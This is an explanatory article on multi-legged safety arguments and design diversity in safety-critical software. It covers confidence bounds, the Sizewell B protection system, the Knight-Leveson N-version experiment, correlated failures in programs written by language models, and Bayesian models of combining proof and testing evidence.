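# Multi-legged safety arguments: diversity and correlated failure

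## Stating a safety claim and the arguments for it

A multi-legged safety argument uses two or more different lines of evidence to support one claim about a system, in the hope that if one line is flawed, the others will still support the claim. Engineers use such arguments for systems whose failure could kill people, such as reactor protection, air traffic control and military equipment. They use them especially for the software in those systems, because even a fairly small program has too many possible inputs to test them all.

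Much of the theory comes from Bev Littlewood, Robin Bloomfield, Peter Bishop and David Wright, who worked at City University's Centre for Software Reliability in London. Bloomfield and Bishop also belonged to Adelard, a safety consultancy. Adelard helped to assess the reactor software described below and contributed to British aviation and defence standards, as Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra recount in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. The nuclear industry paid for part of the group's research.

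### Claim, confidence and leg

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, a reactor protection system monitors the plant's sensors and shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Each time it must act is called a demand, and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. The claim in this example is that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

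A program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time. It still makes sense to give software a probability of failure, because nobody knows which inputs the plant will produce or which of them would trigger a fault.

An assessor also cannot be certain that the claim is true. Confidence is the assessor's probability that it is, and doubt is one minus confidence. A claim therefore involves two probabilities, one about the machine and one about what people know of it. It means little without both, because any pfd figure can be claimed with some level of confidence. In an example from Littlewood's 2007 keynote, *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, the same run of successful tests gives 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000, 90% confidence in 1 in 2,000, and 50% confidence in roughly 1 in 6,700.

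A leg is one line of argument for the claim. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) treat each leg as a claim, some evidence and the assumptions that connect the two. The reasoning in a leg can also be flawed, but they set this aside for simplicity.

### Why one leg is seldom enough

The most direct leg is a test. If the true pfd were exactly 0.001, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure would be 0.999 to the power n, which drops to 1% when n reaches 4,603. A worse system would have an even smaller chance. The usual figure for 99% confidence is therefore about 4,600 failure-free demands. The exact number also depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. Someone who begins with every value of the pfd equally likely needs 4,602, which is probably why that number also appears in the literature. If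 one failure occurs during the test, the assessor can still support the claim but needs 6,635 successful demands in total.

For a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the requirement rises to about 46,000 demands. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, gives an average of five minutes per test for one real protection system. At that rate, a single rig would take 16 days to run 4,600 tests and about 160 days to run 46,000. Testing for a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take more than four years. The study group thought 1 in 10,000 was about the lowest pfd that testing could support. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, still sets that limit for any single computer-based safety system in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

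The assumptions behind the arithmetic are a bigger problem than the time testing takes. The arithmetic holds only if the oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an output is correct, catches every failure. The simulated demands must also occur as often as they would in service, and no test may affect the next. Longer testing will not reveal a kind of failure that the oracle cannot recognise.

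Bloomfield and Littlewood put this into a formula. Let a be the doubt that remains after the test if the assumptions hold, and p the probability that they are false. The claim can be wrong in either situation, so

doubt = (chance the claim is false if the assumptions hold) × (1 - p) + (chance it is false if they do not hold) × p.

The chance in the first bracket is at most a. Nobody knows the chance in the second, so they take the worst case and set it to 1:

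doubt ≤ a(1 - p) + p.

With a = p = 0.01, the bound is 0.0199. An assessor who is 99% sure of the assumptions must therefore allow for about twice as much doubt as one who takes them for granted. Ten times as much testing would cut a to about 10^-20, but the bound would still be about 0.01. Mathematical proof has the same limit. If a team proves that a program implements its formal specification, a is zero, but the specification may not describe what the engineers wanted, so doubt can still be as large as p.

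Bloomfield and Littlewood treat p as fixed, but it should be the probability that the assumptions are false given the test results. A very long run with no detected failures suggests that the system is reliable, though it could also mean that the oracle is missing failures.

### What a confidence figure means for risk

Whoever designs the rest of the plant wants a single number, the chance that the protection system fails the next time the reactor needs it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked in *Confidence* how bad that number could be when an expert will commit to only one statement: "my doubt that the pfd is below y is x". The most pessimistic belief compatible with it puts probability 1 - x on a pfd right at y, and probability x on a pfd of 1, a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

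(1 - x)y + x = x + y - xy.

For 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000, this comes to 0.01099, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Engineers sometimes try to avoid this by showing with high confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, then relying only on 1 in 1,000. The formula supports this approach, but only if their confidence is at least 99.91%. If the plant needs 1 in 100,000, the expert must be more than 99.999% confident, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would claim such confidence or be believed.

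Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues conceded in 2011, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, that the worst case is too conservative to be of practical use for an expert who has seen no tests since forming the belief. The worst-case figure falls quickly with testing, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. For an expert with 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 2,000 or better, it falls from 1.05% to 0.057% after 50 failure-free demands. For the same reason, 1.1% is the wrong figure for someone whose 99% confidence comes entirely from 4,602 failure-free tests and who trusts the assumptions completely. If they started from equal belief in every pfd, they should put the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 in 4,604.

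But this improvement depends on a perfect oracle and realistic demands. If the doubt is about those assumptions, clean tests may do nothing to rule out the worst case, and the 1.1% figure applies again. Doubt about assumptions therefore weakens the claim most, and it is also the doubt that more of the same evidence does least to remove.

Real experts' beliefs fall between these extremes. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function in a nuclear case study over several rounds. Three were sceptics who gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the pfd was below 1 in 100, yet the average over their beliefs was about 1 in 100, because even a small probability that the system is very bad raises the average considerably.

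### Four kinds of two-legged argument

Engineers add a second leg to a safety argument when they distrust the first leg's assumptions or cannot collect enough evidence for it. Bloomfield and Littlewood found four rather different arrangements of legs in use.

UK Defence Standard 00-55, the 1997 standard for safety-critical software in military equipment, pairs proof with testing. One leg is a logical proof that the program is free of some class of faults, and the other is a statistical claim based on tests. Only the tests bear directly on the pfd, but each leg compensates for a weakness in the other. Tests that check the program against the engineers' actual requirements can expose a mistaken formal specification, and a proof helps when testing for long enough is impractical. The legs are also linked, because a single test failure of a type that the proof excluded would invalidate the proof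 leg.

Another safety argument has one leg based on the quality of the development process and a second based on an evaluation of the finished product. A good process is indirect evidence of safety, since careful teams can still write a bad program. Evaluation provides direct evidence and includes testing and static analysis (examining the code without running it). Both legs rely heavily on expert judgement, and faults found in the product are also evidence against the process.

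The Civil Aviation Authority's SW01, a 2001 standard for air traffic software, allows a full, complicated leg to be paired with a deliberately simple back-up leg that makes up for the first leg's worst weaknesses. Hardware designers often pair a sophisticated main system with a simple back-up in the same way. For a safety argument, this approach works only if someone knows where the main leg is weak.

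Finally, separate teams may judge the same evidence without talking to each other. This can catch an analyst's mistake, but any flaw in the evidence affects both teams. Littlewood and Bloomfield seem to have been unsure whether this counts as a second leg. The 1998 study group, on which both sat, warned against confusing independent assessment of largely identical evidence with a separate leg, but six years later the two of them listed it as a kind of two-legged argument. The stricter usage is safer, because different people can make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite Henrion and Fischhoff's 1986 study, which found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century, despite repeated experiments and peer review.

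None of this shows how much confidence a second leg adds. Defence Standard 00-56, a companion to 00-55, also recommended two diverse legs but gave no guidance on this.

### Sizewell B

The best-documented case is Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, which has been generating since February 1995 (ONR, 2025). It has a primary protection system that runs identical copies of its software in four channels, and a secondary system built from simple hardwired electronics. Together they had to reach a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million. According to Littlewood, the plan was to achieve this with 1 in 10,000 from the primary system and 1 in 1,000 from the secondary. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the systems fail independently. ONR regards that assumption as an open question for two complex computer systems, but at Sizewell B it was justified on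 the grounds that the secondary system contained no software.

The argument for the primary system combined evidence about how it was developed with evidence about the system itself. Two of the regulator's inspectors, Hunns and Wainwright (1992), set out the "special case procedure" behind the argument in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*. In 1991 a minister had told Parliament that the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The buyer's assessment took about as much effort as the development. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of the checking. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes another, a programme of tests on a representative set of the equipment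 using a harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The study group counted part of the assessors' work as a separate leg because the assessors used different techniques from the supplier and produced new evidence.

The experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original claim of 1 in 10,000 with sufficient confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the primary system, partly because the secondary system could support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The regulator accepted this.

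In Littlewood's reconstruction of the informal reasoning, people had some confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 but not enough, so they claimed 1 in 1,000 and treated it as true. By the worst-case formula, this is sound if confidence in the stronger figure was at least 99.91%, but Bishop and colleagues report that there was no clear answer to how confident anyone had been in either figure. Some specialists had wanted statistical testing before the licence, with thousands of demands drawn at random to match real operation. They wanted more confidence in the same pfd, not a lower pfd, and the study group could find no principle for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary.

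The operators may have taken a risk, but extensive statistical tests after licensing supported a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence, and Littlewood said in 2007 that nobody had reported a software failure in operation. The tests are much stronger evidence than the operating record, because a reactor protection system faces few real demands.

British nuclear practice still follows this pattern. ONR asks for "production excellence" and "independent confidence building", and expects less of one leg when the other is strong, provided both are sound. If the independent checks find many faults, the operator must correct them and re-examine the production process. The legs can overlap, however. EDF Energy (2024) presents the supplier's development process as one leg, and lists the supplier's pedigree, static analysis and black-box testing as possible evidence for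 the other. An assessor who chose pedigree would be relying on the supplier's reputation for both legs.

### What to write down for each leg

Before combining anything, an assessor should therefore put each leg on paper in the same terms. For the example claim, with a testing leg and a proof leg, the record might look like this:

| | Testing leg | Proof leg |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | The program has no faults, so the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 |
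| Evidence | 4,603 demands without a failure | A completed proof that the program implements its formal specification |
| Assumptions | The oracle catches every failure; demands match real operation; tests do not affect one another | The formal specification captures the engineers' requirements |
| Doubt if the assumptions hold (a) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Probability that they are false (p) | A judgement, with reasons | A judgement, with reasons |
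| Effect of one test failure | More tests needed | The leg collapses |
| Sources | Test team, simulator, requirements document | Proof team, formal specification, requirements document |

The requirements document appears in both columns. If its writers overlooked some kind of accident, the simulator may never produce it and the specification may not cover it, so both legs could look perfect and still be wrong. The assessor cannot work out how likely that is from the two values of p alone, however carefully judged, and also needs the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect this to be higher than the product of the separate probabilities that each set is false, because someone who finds that the tests misrepresented real operation has reason to wonder what else the engineers misunderstood.

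## Checking whether separately built systems fail independently

Engineers encountered this problem in software before they encountered it in safety arguments. Every copy of a program contains the same faults, so a second copy gives little protection against them. In the late 1970s researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same requirements. A reactor might have two versions, either of which can shut it down, while an aircraft might have three and act on the majority output. If two versions each failed on one demand in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one demand in a million. Early advocates seem to have assumed that teams working separately would produce programs that failed independently, as *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts.

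### Some demands are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately built programs need not fail independently, even if the teams are perfectly isolated. Their model treats each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. The difficulty function d(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on demand x. It is 0 if every team's program handles x correctly and 0.2 if one in five fails.

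The average pfd of a version is then E[d], the average of d over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. Now draw two versions, with neither draw affecting the other. On a particular demand x, they both fail with probability d(x) × d(x). Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the chance that both fail is the average of that square:

P(both fail) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

(E[d])² is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if d has the same value for every demand that can occur. Separately developed versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if all demands are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

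Suppose that d is 0.01 for a tenth of demands and 0 for the rest. The mean pfd is 0.001, so if the two versions failed independently, both would fail on 1 demand in a million. But on the hard tenth, both fail with probability 0.0001, so the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000. This is ten times higher, even though the teams never communicated. It is higher because a version fails only on hard demands, and on those the other version has a 1 in 100 chance of failing instead of 1 in 1,000.

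Variation in d causes the dependence, whatever the average of d. If every version had a 0.3 probability of failing on each demand, the versions would be very unreliable, but they would fail independently.

The error from assuming independence grows as more versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee made up a plausible difficulty function with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000. A majority vote of five versions improved on a single version by a factor of about 100, whereas assuming independence would give a factor of more than 100,000. Reducing the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, rather than the five needed under independence. If more than half of all possible programs would fail on some demand, adding versions makes the vote on that demand more likely to be wrong.

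Assuming that the development teams are perfectly isolated is also optimistic. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, point out that developers share an education and reference books, and that a correction to the specification reaches every team.

### Requiring different methods

A project manager can do more than keep the teams apart. Forced diversity means requiring them to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model by giving each method its own difficulty function. On a particular demand, a version from method A and a version from method B both fail with probability d_A(x) × d_B(x). Averaging over demands gives

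P(both fail) = E[d_A d_B] = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike it, can be negative. To continue the example, let method B also have d = 0.01 on a tenth of demands and 0 elsewhere. The result depends on how many of the hard demands are the same for both methods:

| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million demands | Covariance (per million) |
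|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | +9 |
| Half | 5 | +4 |
| One in ten | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | -1 |

Even a 50% overlap halves the joint failures, so forced diversity can be worthwhile without achieving independence. To do better than independence, the methods must share fewer hard demands than they would by chance.

That is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. To estimate d for a single demand, an engineer would need many programs written by the same method, and a real project has only one program per method. Littlewood and Miller calculated covariances from two experiments that had produced many programs. One covariance was positive, and the other was negative but came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors.

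Using a different method can also make joint failures more likely if that method is worse. If method B had d = 0.02 on A's hard tenth and 0.05 on another tenth, one version from each method would fail together 20 times per million demands, compared with 10 times for two versions from A. Isolation also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

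Both models describe averages over all the versions that teams might have written. Once two versions exist, each fails on a fixed set of demands, and they fail together on the demands the sets share. If each has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, their joint pfd could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. Eckhardt and Lee note that a lucky pair does not refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. The averages can help a manager choose a development method, but an assessor has to judge the pair the teams actually built.

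### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson described the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program checked radar points against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Before they began, Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

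Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program, counting any mismatch as a failure.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once.

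About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. When checking whether three points lay on a line, others allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. The students' answers about which parts were hardest were "surprisingly similar", as one would expect if the difficulty lies in the problem itself. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so they were not confined to one classroom.

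Diversity still helped. On average, a single program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and a group of three taking a majority vote failed on 4 in 100,000. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about 1 in a million. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise that required no particular development method, included too little testing and used a problem too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous method would have eliminated most of the faults. He and Lyu cited their own experiment with six versions of a flight control program, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical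 pair.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first publication. They said the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. Their programs had lower failure rates than those in any UCLA experiment with published rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard tests. The flight control program was also small, at 1,288 lines compared with an average of 554 for theirs, and its 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity.

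Their best argument was that counting identical faults does not test independence. In their own data, the cosine mistake appeared in four programs but caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times. Many other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA team had not reported how often its versions failed together. A NASA-led group that included Kelly measured this for 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

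The reply is convincing about independence, but it does not settle whether professionals would share fewer faults, since all these experiments used students. However, one of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years' experience, and that participant's failures correlated with those of a student who had none. More testing may not solve the problem either, because the people who write the tests may make the same mistakes as the programmers. Testing of the UCLA versions after acceptance revealed five more faults, including another identical pair. These small numbers fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

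### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the 1986 specification. They used 23 models through five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

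Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the tenfold one in 1986, but the comparison is misleading because the worst version failed so often that it accounts for about three-quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with 5 expected under independence. The count was also 419 for Pascal and for Python, which suggests that the same inputs were responsible each time. Changing the tool did not reliably help. Of 158 pairs from different tools in which both versions had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

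Geometry was again the main cause. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle. Comparing angles at limited precision also caused errors, as it had for the students. Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is fair for the angle errors, because the specification could be read two ways, but the circle error looks like a plain mistake.

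A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The worst group of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. Voting therefore protected well against one bad version, but it could not correct an error that at least two versions in the group shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used more varied tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to 71.8% on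 edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five versions came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so changing the prompt is a poor way to force diversity.

The chance calculation treats all tests within each of the two groups, ordinary and edge-case, as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts an excess over that baseline even for authors with nothing in common, so the 65.9% does not show how much dependence comes from the models. Comparing pairs of programs is more informative, because programs from the same model failed together more than programs from different models. The least correlated pairs came from the stronger models, but different attempts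 by one strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

Both studies used models that have since been surpassed, and today's best models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. It is an open question whether they would share a smaller proportion of the mistakes that remain. This is now easier to investigate, because engineers can cheaply generate hundreds of versions from each model. They could use these to estimate the difficulty functions that Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody would be able to measure in practice, though they would still need a trustworthy oracle and a realistic set of demands.

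### When one channel may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives one way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the systems fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have none. For B, they use the probability that the channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand, instead of its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

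The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

The multiplication is valid because B is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, so a demand that makes A more likely to fail cannot put a fault into B. If A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

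The method suits a device simple enough for engineers to prove correct or analyse completely. Nobody could credibly claim that a second large program has a 99% chance of being perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the condition in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to allow a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

The result also assumes that the two probabilities are known, but a real assessor is unsure of both. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, treat this uncertainty as a separate problem. An assessor cannot simply multiply the best estimates of the two probabilities, because the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values plus their covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a covariance term for programs, and here a similar term arises from the assessor's beliefs.

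Suppose engineers built both channels from the same requirements, and the assessor is 90% confident that the requirements are sound. If they are sound, A's pfd is 0.0005 and B's chance of imperfection is 0.005. If they are flawed, the figures are 0.0055 and 0.055. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, so multiplying them gives a bound of 1 in 100,000. Multiplying within each case before averaging gives about 3.3 in 100,000, more than three times as high, because flawed requirements would make both channels worse.

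## Working out the confidence that two arguments give together

Two legs of an argument can share a weakness. Bloomfield and Littlewood began working out the mathematics in 2003 and expanded it the following year. Littlewood and David Wright then studied one example in much more detail.

### Bounds for two legs

Suppose that two testing legs support the same claim. Each leaves doubt a if its assumptions hold, and each has a probability p that they are false. Let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood treat a leg with false assumptions as worthless. They also assume that two sound legs support the claim no better than one. The doubt is then at most a if at least one leg is sound, which has probability 1 - r. If neither is sound, they again set the doubt to 1. This gives

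doubt ≤ a(1 - r) + r.

The bound for a single leg has p in place of r, so a second leg helps only if r is smaller than p. With a = p = 0.1, one leg gives 81% confidence. Two legs give 89.1% if r is 0.01, as it is when the assumptions are independent, and 85.5% if r is 0.05. If r is 0.1, the assumptions always fail together, and confidence stays at 81%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood introduce this bound as a special case in which the two sets of assumptions are "mutually exclusive", meaning they cannot both be true. Their numbers rule this out, because if each set has a 90% chance of being true, there is at least an 80% chance that both are. The figures are still correct, because the bound follows from the assumption that two sound legs are no better than one.

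That assumption is pessimistic, since two sound tests are normally better evidence than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2% confidence instead of 89.1%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think such certainty may be unrealistically optimistic.

The second leg is more useful if it is a proof. When the proof's assumptions hold, the claim is certainly true, whatever is wrong with the tests. Doubt arises only when they are false. The tests may then still be sound, with probability p - r, or both legs may have failed, with probability r:

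doubt ≤ a(p - r) + r.

With a = p = 0.1 and independent assumptions, confidence is 98.1%, compared with 81% from the tests alone and 90% from the proof alone. If r is instead 0.05, the tests' assumptions are false in half the cases where the proof's are false. Confidence then falls to 94.5%, and doubt almost triples. Even unlimited testing, which would reduce a to zero, could then raise confidence only to 95%.

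Forced diversity might make r even smaller than it would be under independence. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be easier to achieve for arguments than for programs, because people may understand the weaknesses of arguments better. But they think a leg that assumes less will probably need more evidence to support the same claim.

### A model with a shared specification

These bounds take r as fixed, just as the single-leg bound takes p as fixed. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a model in which evidence can change the assessor's opinion of the assumptions. The model is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to those that depend directly on it. The assessor supplies probabilities for each quantity given the ones that point to it. The rules of probability then determine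 how a result for one quantity changes beliefs about the others.

The network starts with the specification, which is either right or wrong. The specification affects the system's pfd, because engineers are more likely to build a good system from a right specification. It also affects the oracle, because testers often work out the expected outputs from the specification, or from the understanding of the problem that produced it. A mistake in one is therefore likely to appear in the other. The test result depends on the pfd and the oracle, and the proof result depends on the pfd and the specification. The assessor accepts the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 if the system passes every test and the proof succeeds.

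Littlewood and Wright assume the worst about mistakes in the specification and the oracle: a wrong oracle never reports a failure, and any program passes a proof against a wrong specification. A correct oracle catches every failure that occurs in testing. If the specification is correct, a faulty system can pass the proof leg only through a mistake in the proof, and the assessor decides how likely that is. A faulty system is therefore certain to pass both legs only if the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Littlewood and Wright also assume that the test demands match real operation perfectly, which is not a cautious assumption.

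The final doubt depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle are wrong together. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the specification is right, trusts the proof completely if it is, and sees no failures in 4,602 tests. All the remaining doubt then concerns the 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests catch nearly every bad system and the final doubt is 0.00022. The doubt is more than 400 times higher, at 0.098, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases, because the tests then catch nothing.

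### How much the second leg adds

In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts, which would give 0.014, counts the assessor's initial belief twice. The assessor was about 80% confident before seeing any evidence, which is odds of 4 to 1, and each leg multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If the two results were independent once it was known whether the claim was true, both legs together would raise the odds to about 13 to 1, a doubt of 0.07.

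The model gives less doubt than this because of an odd choice of beliefs. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but the probabilities they print make the association negative. The oracle has a 29% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong, and a 62% chance if the specification is right. Each leg therefore tends to be sound where the other is weak, which is the aim of forced diversity. With the association reversed and everything else unchanged, their formula gives a doubt of 0.12 after the proof, 0.13 after the tests and 0.09 after both. Their main result, that a second leg can cut doubt to about a third, therefore relies on negative dependence, although they expect real dependence to be positive.

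Another of their examples has positive dependence. The assessor starts 80% sure of the specification and 80% sure of the oracle. If the specification is right, a perfect system has a 10% chance of failing the proof, and an imperfect one has a 10% chance of passing. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. The other results depend on how often a wrong specification comes with a wrong oracle. Littlewood and Wright report the figures for 50%, and the other rows follow from their formula:

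| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt after tests | Doubt after tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independence) | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 70% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 100% | 0.088 | 0.104 |

If the two arguments are independent, adding the proof to the tests halves the doubt. With 50% dependence it removes about a sixth of the doubt, and with 70% it removes none. Above 70%, a successful proof makes the assessor less confident. Littlewood and Wright noticed this reversal and wondered whether such strong dependence was plausible. But 70% seems plausible for a project whose testers take the expected outputs straight from the specification.

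### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched for beliefs that would make this reversal much larger. In their main counterexample, the assessor starts with a confidence of 0.8001 that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. A successful proof alone raises this to 0.9659, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 0.9996. Yet the two together give only 0.9671, so adding a successful proof to the tests increases the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

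The reason is easier to see with whole numbers. Imagine a million projects, in the proportions that the assessor believes in:

| Evidence | Projects with this evidence | Of these, pfd above 1 in 1,000 | Confidence | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 199,900 | 0.8001 | 0.03% |
| Successful proof | 8,836 | 301 | 0.9659 | 3.9% |
| Clean tests | 781,900 | 292 | 0.9996 | 0.04% |
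| Both | 8,824 | 290 | 0.9671 | 3.7% |

The tests eliminate nearly all the bad systems. Almost all of the 292 that remain come from projects where both the specification and the oracle are wrong. The proof cannot eliminate these, because any program passes it when the specification is wrong.

The proof does eliminate 99% of the good systems. This assessor thinks that a system with a very low pfd almost certainly still contains some rare fault, and that an attempted proof against a correct specification would nearly always expose it. A successful proof therefore probably means either that the system is one of the few with no faults or that the specification is wrong. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, so the clean tests give very little evidence that the system is reliable.

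Littlewood and Wright put more emphasis on the tests. In their explanation, a long run without failures makes the assessor suspect the oracle, and therefore the specification, which weakens the proof. The tests do have this effect, but it is small. They raise the chance of a wrong specification from 0.034% to 0.042%. Most of the suspicion comes from the successful proof, which then raises the chance to 3.7%.

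Tests without a failure can greatly reduce confidence if the assessor starts with different beliefs. In another of their examples, which involves no proof, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because such a long run raises the assessor's probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in the main counterexample, such as near certainty that the specification is right. The assessor in that example also sees about a 14% chance that the system will fail on more than 90% of demands. The cautious assumptions may exaggerate the effect. Littlewood and Wright say their results largely leave open whether real experts' beliefs would produce it, though they add that they had not foreseen it when they built the model.

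There is another reason to doubt that the effect is common. An assessor's confidence before seeing a result must be the average of the confidence that would follow a success and the confidence that would follow a failure, weighted by how likely each is. So if a successful proof lowers confidence, a failed proof must raise it. In the main counterexample, a failed proof after clean tests would reduce the doubt to between one and two in a million. In that model, a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, so a failed proof would show that the specification was right. It is hard to imagine a regulator becoming more confident in a system because its proof failed.

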